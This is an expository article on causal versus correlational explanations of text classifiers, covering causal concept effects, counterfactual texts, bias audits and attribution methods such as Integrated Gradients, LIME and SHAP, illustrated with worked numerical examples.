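# Correlational and Causal Explanations of Deep Text Classifiers

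## Observation and intervention in explaining a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews, toxic and harmless forum comments, or strong and weak job applications. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why the network assigned a given text to a given class. Explanation methods try to find the reason afterwards. Many report which words or topics occur with a prediction, so their explanations are correlational. A causal explanation is a claim about how the prediction would change if someone changed one thing and treated the rest in a specified way.

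A correlational explanation can easily be mistaken for a causal one. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) gives an example from image recognition. Bicycles and cars often appear in the same street photographs, so many explanation methods will wrongly give "car" as a reason why a classifier answered "bicycle". To find out whether the cars affect the answer, one would have to edit them out and run the classifier again.

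### From a text to class probabilities

The program first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Layers of computation then mix these vectors, so that the vector for "sunny" depends on whether the neighbouring words are about the weather or a smile. The result is the text's representation. The last step computes a score for each class from this representation and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For example, scores of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Encoders such as BERT, a language model that developers train further on labelled examples, work directly in this way. When someone prompts a large language model to classify a text, the class probabilities come from the probabilities of the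 possible answer words. In both cases, the explained model, meaning the classifier whose predictions are being explained, is a function from strings to probabilities, and anyone with access can run it again on a different string.

A local explanation covers a classifier's prediction for one text, while a global explanation covers its behaviour over a whole body of texts. Both can be given in terms of tokens, usually as attribution scores (a number for each token's contribution), or in terms of concepts. A concept is a property of a text that people can name, such as its topic or the writer's gender, and it is not necessarily expressed by any single word. For example, an article about a politician will probably still identify him after his name is deleted.

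An explanation should be faithful, whatever terms it uses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast of reoffending together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome there, because the judge will act on it. Faithfulness is also hard to check, because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and have to use proxies, whose results vary across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls this an open validation problem. Causal claims have an advantage here, since an experiment can at least in principle contradict a claim about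 what would happen under some change.

### The politician and the adjectives

An example used in much of this literature comes from *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021). A classifier labels the sentiment of news articles as positive or negative. One article, a commentary on a speech by Donald Trump, calls the performance "masterful" and the speaker "petty" and "vindictive". Suppose the classifier's output correlates with both the politician an article is about and the adjectives in it. If the name drives the output, the classifier has a political bias, whereas if the adjectives drive it, the classifier is doing roughly what its developers wanted.

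Two classifiers can show the same correlation between a politician's name and their output even if only one of them uses the name, as an invented example shows. Suppose an archive holds 100 articles about politician A and 100 about politician B, and harsh adjectives occur in 80 of the articles about A and 20 of those about B. An adjective classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 when the adjectives are harsh and 0.1 when they are mild, whichever politician the article is about. Its average is 0.74 for A and 0.26 for B, a gap of 0.48. A name classifier gives 0.74 to every article that names A and 0.26 to every article that names B, so its gap is also 0.48. A correlation with adjectives doesn't show that a classifier uses them either, since the name classifier's average is about 0.29 higher on harsh articles than on mild ones, although it does not use adjectives.

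If articles differed in only two properties and the archive contained all four combinations, a cross-tabulation would show the difference. But real articles differ in many respects at once, and some combinations rarely occur.

Observing a value is different from setting it, which is called an intervention. Someone who observes that an article names A also learns that its adjectives are probably harsh, but typing A's name into an article reveals nothing about its adjectives. Judea Pearl's *do*-operator marks interventions. E[f(X) | C = c] is the average output on texts where concept C happens to have the value c, and E[f(X) | do(C = c)] is the average output when someone sets C to c from outside. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains why the two averages differ. When several inputs share a common cause, observing one of them changes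 what we should expect of the others, and intervening on it breaks that link.

Which average one can work out from existing texts depends on which variables influence which, and a causal graph records these influences. It has an arrow from each variable to those it may directly influence. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, because it rules out any direct influence. In a simple graph for the news example, arrows run from the politician to the adjectives, from both of these to the text, and from the text to the classifier's output. A variable's role in the graph depends on which effect one studies. If one studies the effect of the adjectives, the politician is a confounder, a variable that influences both the adjectives and other parts of the text that affect the prediction. If one studies the effect of the politician, the adjectives are a mediator, a variable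 through which the politician exerts part of that effect.

Confounding in the training data can also affect what the classifier learns. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith et al., 2021) describes a classifier that detects a diagnosis in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in how their staff write, so formatting marks predict the diagnosis in the training data. The classifier learns to rely on those marks, and its accuracy falls at new hospitals. Although the formatting has nothing to do with the illness, an explanation that left it out as "merely correlated" would be unfaithful, because the formatting causes the classifier's output.

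*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) follows Pearl in ranking causal questions by the evidence they need: whether A goes together with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether, for this particular input, changing A would have changed B. Evidence for a weaker claim is not enough to support a stronger one. Answering the third question requires a counterfactual text, which is the text as it would have been if one concept had been different and all background factors the same. Researchers can run a classifier on both the original and the counterfactual text, whereas in medicine nobody can observe the same patient both taking a drug and not taking it. The main difficulty is knowing what the counterfactual text should be.

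### Changing the string and changing the concept

"What if the article had been about B?" can mean two things, and people who explain classifiers often slide from one to the other.

The question can be about the string. To answer it, one replaces A's name with B's in the finished article, leaves every other word alone and runs the classifier again. This requires only access to the classifier. Janzing and colleagues distinguish the values fed into an algorithm from the real-world features those values normally record. One only needs to know that inputs cause outputs to reason causally about the values fed in. How politicians, journalists and adjectives influence one another outside the computer does not affect the result.

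The question can also be about the process that produced the text. If the journalist had written about B, she would probably have chosen other adjectives, mentioned other people and perhaps discussed other topics. Which of these would have changed, and how, depends on how journalists write articles. We cannot learn this from the classifier, and we may not be able to learn it from the archive either.

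The invented archive shows how much the answers can differ. Two explanations would produce exactly the same 200 articles. In the first, the politician influences the adjectives because journalists find more to dislike in A. In the second, the articles come from two outlets. One always writes harshly and devotes 80 of its 100 articles to A, while the other always writes mildly and devotes 80 of its 100 to B.

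| Average difference in the probability of "negative", A against B | Adjective classifier | Name classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing existing articles | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Swapping the name in a finished article | 0 | 0.48 |
| Assigning the other politician before writing, if the politician drives the adjectives | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Assigning the other politician before writing, if the outlet drives both | 0 | 0.48 |

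For the adjective classifier, the effect of the concept is either 0.48 or zero, and we can't compute which from the archive unless someone has recorded the outlets. This is why answering the concept question requires assumptions.

Sometimes the assumption is close to a decision about what the concept covers. Feder, Keith and colleagues give the example of rewriting an American text as a British one. "Colors" must become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether one regards a text's subject matter as a consequence of where its author lives. Two careful editors could disagree about this and produce different counterfactual texts, which would lead to different measured effects on the same classifier.

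One way to get a definite answer is to build the process that generates the texts. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) does this for several tasks, including the screening of job applications. In its causal graph, an applicant's gender influences the quality label only through mediators such as education and work experience. To change an applicant's gender, *LIBERTy* sets the new value, updates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, write a new statement with the same invented persona and outline. The new statement may describe different degrees and jobs, which a pronoun swap would leave unchanged. The effects are exact for these synthetic texts, but *LIBERTy* does not claim that its graphs mirror the causal structure of the real world.

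### Two ways to check a classifier for bias

An applicant who suspects that she didn't get an interview because of her first name is asking about the string, while a regulator who wants to know whether women's applications, as women actually write them, fare worse because of gender is asking about the concept. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other.

The string test can show that a single word changes a classifier's output. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 per cent. The sentences differ in only one word, so that word is responsible for the difference in scores. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu,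 2025) describes a large-scale test close to the politician example. It put 1,319 politicians' names into 450 news sentences, in six languages, and used seven language models to classify the sentiment towards the person named. A model that responded only to the other words would give a sentence the same label whatever the name. No model did this in any of the languages, and on average politicians of the left and centre received more positive labels than those of the right and far right. Since the adjectives in each sentence stayed fixed, they cannot explain why its label changed with the name, whereas they could explain a mere correlation between names and labels.

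However, it does so only for a selected set of sentences. Elbouanani and colleagues dropped those in which a new name would produce a falsehood or bad grammar, such as one beginning "US President Donald Trump". That was sensible, but it removes sentences in which the person's identity also shapes the surrounding words, so that changing the name alone is different from changing the identity.

Showing that a name affects a classifier's output also leaves open how the classifier learned that effect. In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) audited a Polish sentiment model from their own laboratory. Politicians' names, given without any surrounding text, scored between 42.3 and 56.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, and party and gender together accounted for about two thirds of the variation. The researchers then intervened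 on the training data by removing the texts that mentioned these politicians and retraining the model. The share of variation explained by party and gender fell to 42 per cent. These figures are rough because the regressions included only 22 names, but the drop suggests that the model had learned part of the bias from human raters' scores for those texts. The removal was incomplete, since the data still contained posts about one politician's late brother, a former president with the same surname.

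Swapping one identity word for another can change a classifier's output even if the classifier is not biased. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". The first is a common insult and the second is not, so a good toxicity classifier should score them differently. A classifier can also be biased when the swap changes nothing. If developers replace every identity word with one placeholder, the classifier necessarily passes any test that swaps single identity words, but it can still treat groups differently through other signals in the text, such as "church" and "temple" in "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple".

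The measured effect of a concept can combine several causal routes. Toker and colleagues changed an applicant's gender and added up the absolute changes in class probabilities. The total was 0.43 for DeBERTa, an encoder they had fine-tuned on their data, and 0.21 for GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned. The corresponding effect on the label, which they had built into the data, was 0.37. They suspect that GPT-4o's lower total reflects deliberate adjustment after its initial training. But each total includes both gender's direct effect on the text and its effect through education and experience. A classifier that responded only to qualifications would still show an effect of gender, because gender influences qualifications in the constructed data. Whether that counts as discrimination is a judgment about which routes are acceptable, which measurement can't settle.

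Some critics object to asking the concept question about race. Feder, Keith and colleagues report doubts about whether anyone could intervene on race, since it is bound up with so much of a person's life, and a proposal to test observable proxies such as names instead. Garg and colleagues take the same approach, and stress that they manipulate words in a text, not the identities of people. This makes their intervention well defined, but it cannot show how the classifier would treat what the same person would have written had she belonged to another group.

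## Deciding which effect the explanation should report

Someone who asks about a concept rather than a string still has to decide which effect they mean. "Praise of the service raises this classifier's score by 0.48" could be a comparison of existing restaurant reviews or a claim about what people would have written if the waiter had behaved differently. It could describe an average or a single review. It could also include or exclude the effect of good service on what people write about the food. For the same classifier, the effect can be 0.48 under one reading and 0 under another.

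### CaCE, ICaCE and CONEXP

The causal concept effect, or CaCE, is the average change in a classifier's output when someone sets a concept C to the value c′ instead of c:

CaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

Here f is the classifier, X is a text, and E is the average over the texts that a writing process would produce. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* introduced the name CaCE for image classifiers. Medical statisticians call the same quantity the average treatment effect, with a drug in place of the concept and the patient's health in place of the classifier's output. The average depends on the writing process, so one classifier can have different CaCEs on two review sites whose users write differently.

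The result is a list with one number per class. Feder and colleagues reduce it to a single number by adding up the absolute values. If the probabilities of three classes go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.6. This sum is a convenient measure of the effect's size, but it doesn't show which class became more probable.

For a single text x, the corresponding quantity is the individual causal concept effect:

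ICaCE = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x)

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) define it this way in *CEBaB*, a collection of restaurant reviews with human-written counterfactual versions. U is the state of the world behind the text, such as a particular guest's evening at a restaurant. The formula still contains an average because the guest could have described the same evening in several ways. Toker and colleagues fix every source of randomness in their synthetic texts, which leaves exactly one counterfactual text, so no average is needed.

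The conditional difference, CONEXP, is CaCE without the do-operators:

CONEXP = E[f(X) | C = c′] − E[f(X) | C = c]

Anyone with a set of texts, their concept labels and the classifier's outputs can compute CONEXP. Its value is the same for every text, and it can differ from zero even when the classifier does not use the concept at all. In an experiment with coloured bars where this happened, CaCE was 0 and CONEXP was 0.21.

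### A classifier that ignores the service

Suppose a classifier gives each review a score of 0.2 + 0.6F, where F is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it doesn't. Praise for the service doesn't affect the score. Half of the reviews praise the service. Of these, 90 per cent also praise the food, compared with only 10 per cent of the other reviews.

The average score is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74 for reviews that praise the service and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 for the rest. CONEXP for service is therefore 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48.

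Whether 0.48 is also a causal effect depends on why the two kinds of praise go together. Perhaps well-run restaurants have both good cooks and good waiters. The causal graph then has arrows from management to food and from management to service, but none between food and service. Setting the service to "praised" therefore doesn't change what reviews say about the food. Whichever value the service is set to, half of all reviews praise the food and the average score is 0.5, so the effect of service is 0.

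Or perhaps a friendly waiter puts guests in a good mood, which leads them to praise the food. Now an arrow runs from service to food. When service is set to "praised", 90 per cent of guests praise the food, compared with 10 per cent when it is set to "not praised", and the effect is 0.48.

As in the politician example, both graphs predict the same archive, in which 45 per cent of reviews praise both food and service, 45 per cent praise neither, 5 per cent praise only the food and 5 per cent praise only the service.

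In the graph with the friendly waiter, 0.48 is the total effect of service, summed over all routes from the concept to the output. The direct effect is the change in the score when the service changes but the remarks about the food stay the same. It is 0 because the score depends only on those remarks.

| Effect of praising the service | Management drives both | Service influences food |
|---|---|---|
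| CONEXP | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0.48 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 |

Whether the explanation should report the total or the direct effect depends on the question. A restaurant owner who wonders whether training the waiters would improve the restaurant's automatic scores needs the total effect, while a developer who wants to know whether the classifier reacts to remarks about waiters needs the direct effect.

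### Which concepts to hold fixed

Researchers use the name CaCE for both direct and total effects. Under the 2019 definition, setting one concept leaves all the others unchanged, including mediators, so the result is a direct effect. The paper acknowledges that the others cannot always stay unchanged, for example when two concepts exclude each other. Toker and colleagues let a change spread to every concept that depends on the changed one, which gives a total effect. Two papers can therefore correctly report different CaCEs for the same concept and classifier.

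When a language model writes the counterfactual text, the prompt has to specify whether the direct or the total effect is wanted. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, illustrate this with a patient's description of a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste, where the cough may contribute to the sore throat. For the direct effect of the cough, they instructed GPT-4 to make it weaker and keep the other two symptoms fixed. For the total effect, they instructed it to keep only the loss of taste fixed and added that a cough could affect the throat. GPT-4 made the sore throat milder in one example but not in the other. Both results are plausible for an individual patient. But the average effect is only right if the throat improves in the right share of texts, and Gat and colleagues warn that a language model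 may lack that information.

Some causal graphs rule out a direct effect. In an example from Feder and colleagues, a clinical note depends only on the treatment a doctor recommends, and the recommendation depends only on whether the patient is depressed. Nobody can write the note that would result if the depression changed but the recommendation stayed the same.

With existing texts, holding a concept fixed means comparing only texts that agree on it. Pearl's back-door criterion is a rule for choosing these concepts when one wants the total effect. A set of concepts Z satisfies it if it meets two conditions:

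- no member of Z is downstream of C, the concept under study;
- Z blocks every path between C and the output that begins with an arrow into C.

A path through a common cause or a mediator carries association until one holds that variable fixed. A path through a common effect, where two arrows meet, carries none until one holds the common effect fixed. If Z satisfies the criterion, and every combination of values occurs in the data, existing texts are enough to compute the interventional average:

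E[f(X) | do(C = c)] = Σ P(Z = z) · E[f(X) | C = c, Z = z], summed over the values z

In the graph where management drives both concepts, praise of the food satisfies the criterion because it isn't downstream of service and holding it fixed blocks the path that runs back through the management. Reviews that praise the food score 0.8 whatever they say about the service, and the others score 0.2, so the formula gives 0. In the friendly-waiter graph, praise of the food is downstream of service, so the criterion excludes it. Nothing needs to be held fixed, and CONEXP already equals the total effect. An analyst who held praise of the food fixed anyway would again get 0, but in this graph that is the direct effect, so the analyst needs the graph to interpret the result.

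Holding more things fixed can also bias an estimate. Food and service both influence the number of stars a guest gives. Among three-star reviews, those that praise the service probably complain about something else, so comparing only three-star reviews makes good service look like a sign of bad food. So when Gat and colleagues estimate the effect of service, they hold food, noise and ambiance fixed but not the overall rating.

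### An average or a single review

A developer deciding whether to release a classifier will usually want the average effect, whereas someone disputing one prediction wants the effect for that text. Abraham and colleagues build their main measure on individual effects because they want to know what caused a model's output for an actual input. An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a concept raises the score by 0.3 for half the texts and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, its CaCE is 0.

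Individual effects are harder to establish, even for someone who knows the graph. In the friendly-waiter graph, 100 guests could include 80 who praise the food only if the service is good, ten who always praise it and ten who never do. They could instead include 90 who praise it only if the service is good and ten who praise it only if the service is bad. In both populations, 90 guests would praise the food after good service and ten after bad service, so the CaCE is 0.48. For a review that praises both the food and the service, bad service would certainly have lowered the score by 0.6 in the second population. In the first, there is a one in nine chance that the guest always praises the food and the score would have stayed the same. Randomly assigning waiters to tables would not distinguish the two populations either.

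The two effects also differ in whether a counterfactual has to keep the writer's style. According to Gat and colleagues, a counterfactual for one text should by definition keep it. For an average effect, keeping the style is optional because style is independent of the concepts in their graph, but doing so makes estimates from small samples more precise.

### Removing a concept or changing its value

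"The effect of the food" also does not specify what the food is compared with. Feder and colleagues distinguish changing a concept's value from removing the concept. For removal, they imagine a second writing process that handles all other concepts as before but produces the same text whatever the value of the removed concept. Without the condition about the other concepts, a process that always produced a blank page would qualify.

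*CEBaB* allows both comparisons, since each aspect of a review can be positive, negative or unknown, meaning not expressed in the review. Abraham and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up four-star review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." The rating falls to two stars if the lobster becomes terrible and to three if the review doesn't mention it. The rating rises to five whether the waiter becomes friendly or goes unmentioned. Food therefore seems more important than service when the aspects are reversed, by two stars to one, but equally important when they are removed. These are ratings of the text, not outputs of a classifier, but the same ambiguity affects a classifier's scores.

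An explanation therefore has to give the concept's value before and after the change. For some concepts, "removal" also means hiding the value from the reader. A writer still has an age, for example, even if the text doesn't reveal it.

### Getting the ranking right

Many people who use explanations care less about the exact size of an effect than about which of two concepts matters more. Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if its expected scores rank any two concept changes in the same order as their causal effects:

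E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] if and only if CaCE(C₁) > CaCE(C₂)

S is the score that the method gives to a concept change, and the expectation is over datasets drawn from the same process. The scores can be on any scale. Gat and colleagues regard order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement for faithfulness. They prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are order-faithful for every process that generates texts. They also prove that, for any method that uses only observed data, one can slightly modify the process and choose a classifier so that the method gets a ranking wrong.

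The proof of the first part starts from Gat and colleagues' definition of an approximate counterfactual, a text on which the classifier's output equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. The method's score is the average, over a dataset, of the output with C at c′ minus the output with C at c. The errors cancel in expectation, so the expected score equals the CaCE, and the scores therefore rank the effects correctly on average.

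That definition is hard to satisfy. It refers to error in the classifier's output, not in the text, so fluency does not determine whether a rewrite qualifies. Suppose an editor turns praise of the service into criticism and, in one review out of ten, also tones down the praise of the food until it no longer counts as praise. For reviews that originally praised both, using the classifier from above and the graph in which service has no effect on food, the average error is −0.06, although the true effect is 0. If the classifier also subtracted 0.03 for complaints about noise, the explanation would wrongly show criticism of the service as lowering the output more than complaints about noise. Writing several counterfactuals for each review and averaging them, as Gat and colleagues recommend, reduces random error but not an error that is always in the same direction.

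The proof of the second part uses a hidden confounder, and the restaurant example can show how. Suppose that every review that praises the food also names a dish, that no other review does, and that nobody has labelled this concept. Let H be 1 if a review names a dish. Compare two classifiers:

- Classifier A gives a score of 0.2 + 0.6F.
- Classifier B gives a score of 0.2 + 0.7H − 0.1F.

H and F are equal in every existing review, so both classifiers give 0.8 to reviews that praise the food and 0.2 to all others. Now suppose that naming a dish leads people to praise it, and not the other way round. Changing F from 0 to 1 then has no effect on H, and it raises A's score by 0.6 but lowers B's by 0.1. If service influences neither H nor F, its effect is 0 for both classifiers. Praise of the food therefore ranks above praise of the service for A and below it for B. A method that computes its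 scores from existing texts, their labels and the classifier's outputs has the same data for A and B, so it must give both the same scores and be wrong about at least one of them.

The general proof works the same way. Gat and colleagues start with a concept whose effect exceeds another's by d, and add a hidden variable that always changes with that concept. They then add one term for the concept and one for the hidden variable to the classifier, and these cancel in all existing data. Intervening on the concept changes it without changing the hidden variable, so the terms no longer cancel. This is meant to lower the concept's effect by 2d, which puts it below the other's. The terms printed in the appendix have the wrong signs and would raise the effect by 2d, but swapping the signs repairs the proof.

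### Whether the theorem also applies to matching

Matching replaces the counterfactual text with an existing text that differs in the concept and is otherwise similar. A matching procedure that uses only the texts, the outputs and the concept's labels is non-causal under Gat and colleagues' definition, which covers any function of these. Yet they present matching as a way to approximate counterfactuals, which would place it under the favourable part of the theorem.

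Matching fails in the example as well. For a review that praises the food, every possible match without such praise also names no dish. Both classifiers' outputs therefore drop from 0.8 to 0.2, and matching gives an effect of 0.6 for classifier B, where the true effect is −0.1. Labelling more concepts would not help as long as reviews name a dish exactly when they praise the food. Both parts of the theorem can therefore apply to matching. It ranks concepts correctly when the matches have zero average error, but a hidden confounder can make that condition false in a way the data cannot reveal. The same applies to the back-door formula when a relevant concept is missing from Z.

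An edited text can avoid this problem because it adds something new to the data. If someone writes a review that names a dish and criticises it, A gives it 0.2 and B gives it 0.9. However, the editor has to know to keep the dish's name. An editor who considers naming a dish part of praising the food will delete both the name and the praise, and will also report 0.6 for B. The favourable part of the theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the editor approximates the right counterfactual.

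The theorem thus doesn't justify trusting a method just because it produces counterfactuals, or show how often methods based on observed data go wrong in practice. The "small" modification in the theorem is a hidden variable that fully determines whether a concept takes one of the two values under study. Real archives usually contain exceptions, such as a review that names a dish and complains about it, and a few would be enough to distinguish A from B.

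### The graph as an unproven assumption

A sceptic can object that this replaces one doubtful explanation with another. CONEXP can at least be computed from data that anyone can inspect, whereas the total effect of service in the example is 0 or 0.48, depending on one's beliefs about waiters and moods. Proponents of causal methods concede much of this. Gat and colleagues describe the graph as an expression of "our causal beliefs", and Feder and colleagues add that it is unclear which concepts should count as generating a text.

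*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* states that no statistical test can establish the absence of hidden confounding. It proposes two checks that can reveal errors but not rule them out. The estimated effect of the class label itself should be large, and the estimated effect of a random dummy concept should be close to zero. An analyst could choose the wrong graph for the restaurant reviews and still pass both checks.

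The usual reply is that methods without a graph also depend on causal assumptions, which their users never wrote down. Anyone who reads CONEXP as an effect has assumed that nothing influences both the concept and the rest of the text. Shapley values, a popular way of dividing a prediction among a model's inputs, are a more precise example. A review that praises both food and service, treated here as the two inputs, scores 0.8, which is 0.3 above the average. The marginal version of the method ignores what one input reveals about the other and credits all 0.3 to the food. The conditional version uses that information and credits 0.18 to the food and 0.12 to the service. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proves that the marginal version gives the causally correct division if all the dependence between inputs comes from confounding, and that the conditional version does so if it all comes from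 mutual interaction. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains the conditional result by pointing out that conditioning on one input has the same consequences as drawing an arrow from it to the other. The calculation therefore treats service as a cause of food at one step and food as a cause of service at another, and few of its users would defend both assumptions.

This reply is right about the alternatives, but it does not make any particular graph more credible. *CAGE* (2024) assumes less by using graphs that put groups of variables in causal order and leave the relations within each group partly open. That helps when the uncertain relations don't affect the answer, but in the restaurant example the relation between food and service is uncertain and does affect it.

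An analyst can still report what each defensible graph implies. For the restaurant reviews, the direct effect of service is 0 in both graphs, so a developer can tell whether the classifier reacts to remarks about waiters without deciding which graph is correct. Answering the owner's question about training waiters requires evidence from outside the archive, such as a trial in which the restaurant randomly assigns its best waiters to tables.

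## What token and concept attribution scores measure

Most explanation software doesn't require a causal graph. The user supplies a classifier and a text and gets an attribution score for every token. Different methods often give quite different scores for the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. The paper traces much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what replaces a missing word. It also states that most attribution methods, including all those that use gradients, compute associations, which can be interpreted as causal only under assumptions about how the data arose.

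Several popular attribution methods for text classifiers measure causal effects, because they run the classifier on changed strings. This intervention needs no assumptions about how people write. The effect measured differs from method to method. Suppose a review praises the food with two words, "delicious" and "superb", and the classifier gives a score of 1 to any text with at least one of these words and 0 to any other text. How much did each word contribute to the score of 1?

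### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

For each number in the vector that represents a token, a gradient method computes how fast the classifier's score changes when only that number changes very slightly. To get one attribution score per token, developers often multiply each number by its rate and add up the products.

A gradient requires words that can be present to a degree, so let *a* and *b* be the strengths of "delicious" and "superb" in the example, from 0 for absent to 1 for fully present. Let the score be *a* + *b*, capped at 1. In the actual review, *a* + *b* is 2, so weakening either word slightly leaves the score at 1, and both gradients are 0.

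In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) object to gradients because a function can rise from 0 to 1 and then flatten out, which makes its gradient at the input 0 even though the input affected the output. The zero correctly describes the effect of a slight change to the input, but few people who look at a coloured text are asking about slight changes.

Their own method, Integrated Gradients, compares the text with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. For text they suggest vectors of zeros. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients on the way:

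IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the classifier, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. In the example, both words gain strength together. Until each reaches half strength, the output rises at a rate of 1 with either word. After that, the output is capped and the gradients are 0, so each word gets an attribution score of 0.5. The attribution scores always add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

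Integrated Gradients divides up the effect of one large change, from the baseline to the whole text. The points in between are mixtures, such as half the vector for "superb", that no string produces. The result is a causal statement about how the network responds to vectors, and it depends on the baseline. With a bland review as the baseline, the method would divide up the effect of a different change.

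### Token deletion and LIME

Token deletion, the simplest method, removes one token, reruns the classifier on the otherwise unchanged text, and subtracts the new output from the original. The score shows whether the prediction would have been different without that token.

In the example, either "delicious" or "superb" is enough for a score of 1, so deleting only one of them leaves the score unchanged, and both words get an attribution of 0. Each zero is correct for that single deletion, but it doesn't mean the classifier ignores praise of the food, since deleting both words lowers the score by 1. Deleting a word can also change the meaning or grammar of what remains. "The waiter was not rude" becomes a complaint without "not" and an unfinished sentence without "rude".

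*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which deletes many words at once. LIME draws random subsets of the text's words, runs the classifier on each reduced text, and fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present. The fit gives more weight to reduced texts that resemble the original. Each word's coefficient is its score, and the user limits how many words get one. A LIME score is therefore an average effect of a word's presence across texts similar to the original, with various other words also deleted.

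The size of that neighbourhood strongly affects the result. The two praise words allow four versions of the review, with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0. Suppose the full version has a weight of 1, each version with one praise word 0.5, and the version with neither 0.1. The best-fitting formula, with a constant term, then gives each word 0.2. Equal weights would give each word 0.5, and almost no weight on the version with neither would give each nearly 0. LIME also draws its subsets at random, and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) mentions documented instability across repeated runs.

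Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages. LIME showed that one of its predictions rested partly on "Posting", a word with no connection to either subject. The word occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to "Atheism". That correlation explains how the classifier came to use the word. The LIME score is a different kind of evidence, because LIME computes it by removing words and measuring how the classifier's output changes.

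### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The tokens are now the members. One starts with none of them, adds them in some order, and records how much the classifier's output rises when each arrives. A token's score is its average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(Sᵢ and i) − v(Sᵢ)]

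Sᵢ is the set of tokens that arrive before token i, and v(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are available. In the example, whichever praise word arrives first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5.

Deletion gives 0 and SHAP gives 0.5 for the same word in the same review, with the same classifier, and neither score is wrong. Deletion measures the word's effect with the rest of the review present, while SHAP averages its effect over situations in which some of the rest is missing. Sarpong and Commey describe one version of the Shapley value as the change in the prediction from setting an input to its baseline value. That description fits deletion better, and would lead a reader to expect 0 in this example.

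SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree here, but they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of 0 for both inputs and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to it. Changing either input alone leaves the function at 0, so Shapley values split the change equally and give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

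A text of 20 tokens has more than a million subsets, so software estimates Shapley values from a sample of them. KernelSHAP, a common procedure, fits a linear formula much as LIME does, but with different weights. In a text of ten tokens, a version missing one token has a weight of 0.1, and a version missing five has a weight of about 0.0014. A version with only one token left also has a weight of 0.1, although LIME would give it a low weight because it is far from the original. The full and empty texts have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for those two texts.

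| Method | What changes | What stays fixed in each comparison | Score of each praise word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One token's vector, very slightly | The other tokens' vectors | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | All tokens' vectors together, from baseline to text | The direction of the path | 0.5 |
| Deletion | One token, completely | All other tokens | 0 |
| LIME | Random groups of words | The order of the words that remain | 0.2 with the weights above |
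| SHAP | One token, added to a set of others | That set, which varies between comparisons | 0.5 |

### A score of 0.25 for an unused input

A classifier needs a complete input, so SHAP has to replace missing tokens with something. One option is a fixed baseline, such as a placeholder. Another is to average the output over possible values of the missing inputs, and researchers have disagreed for years about which values to use. The conditional version uses values that occur together with the available inputs. The interventional version, called the marginal version above, uses values that occur in the data as a whole, regardless of the available inputs.

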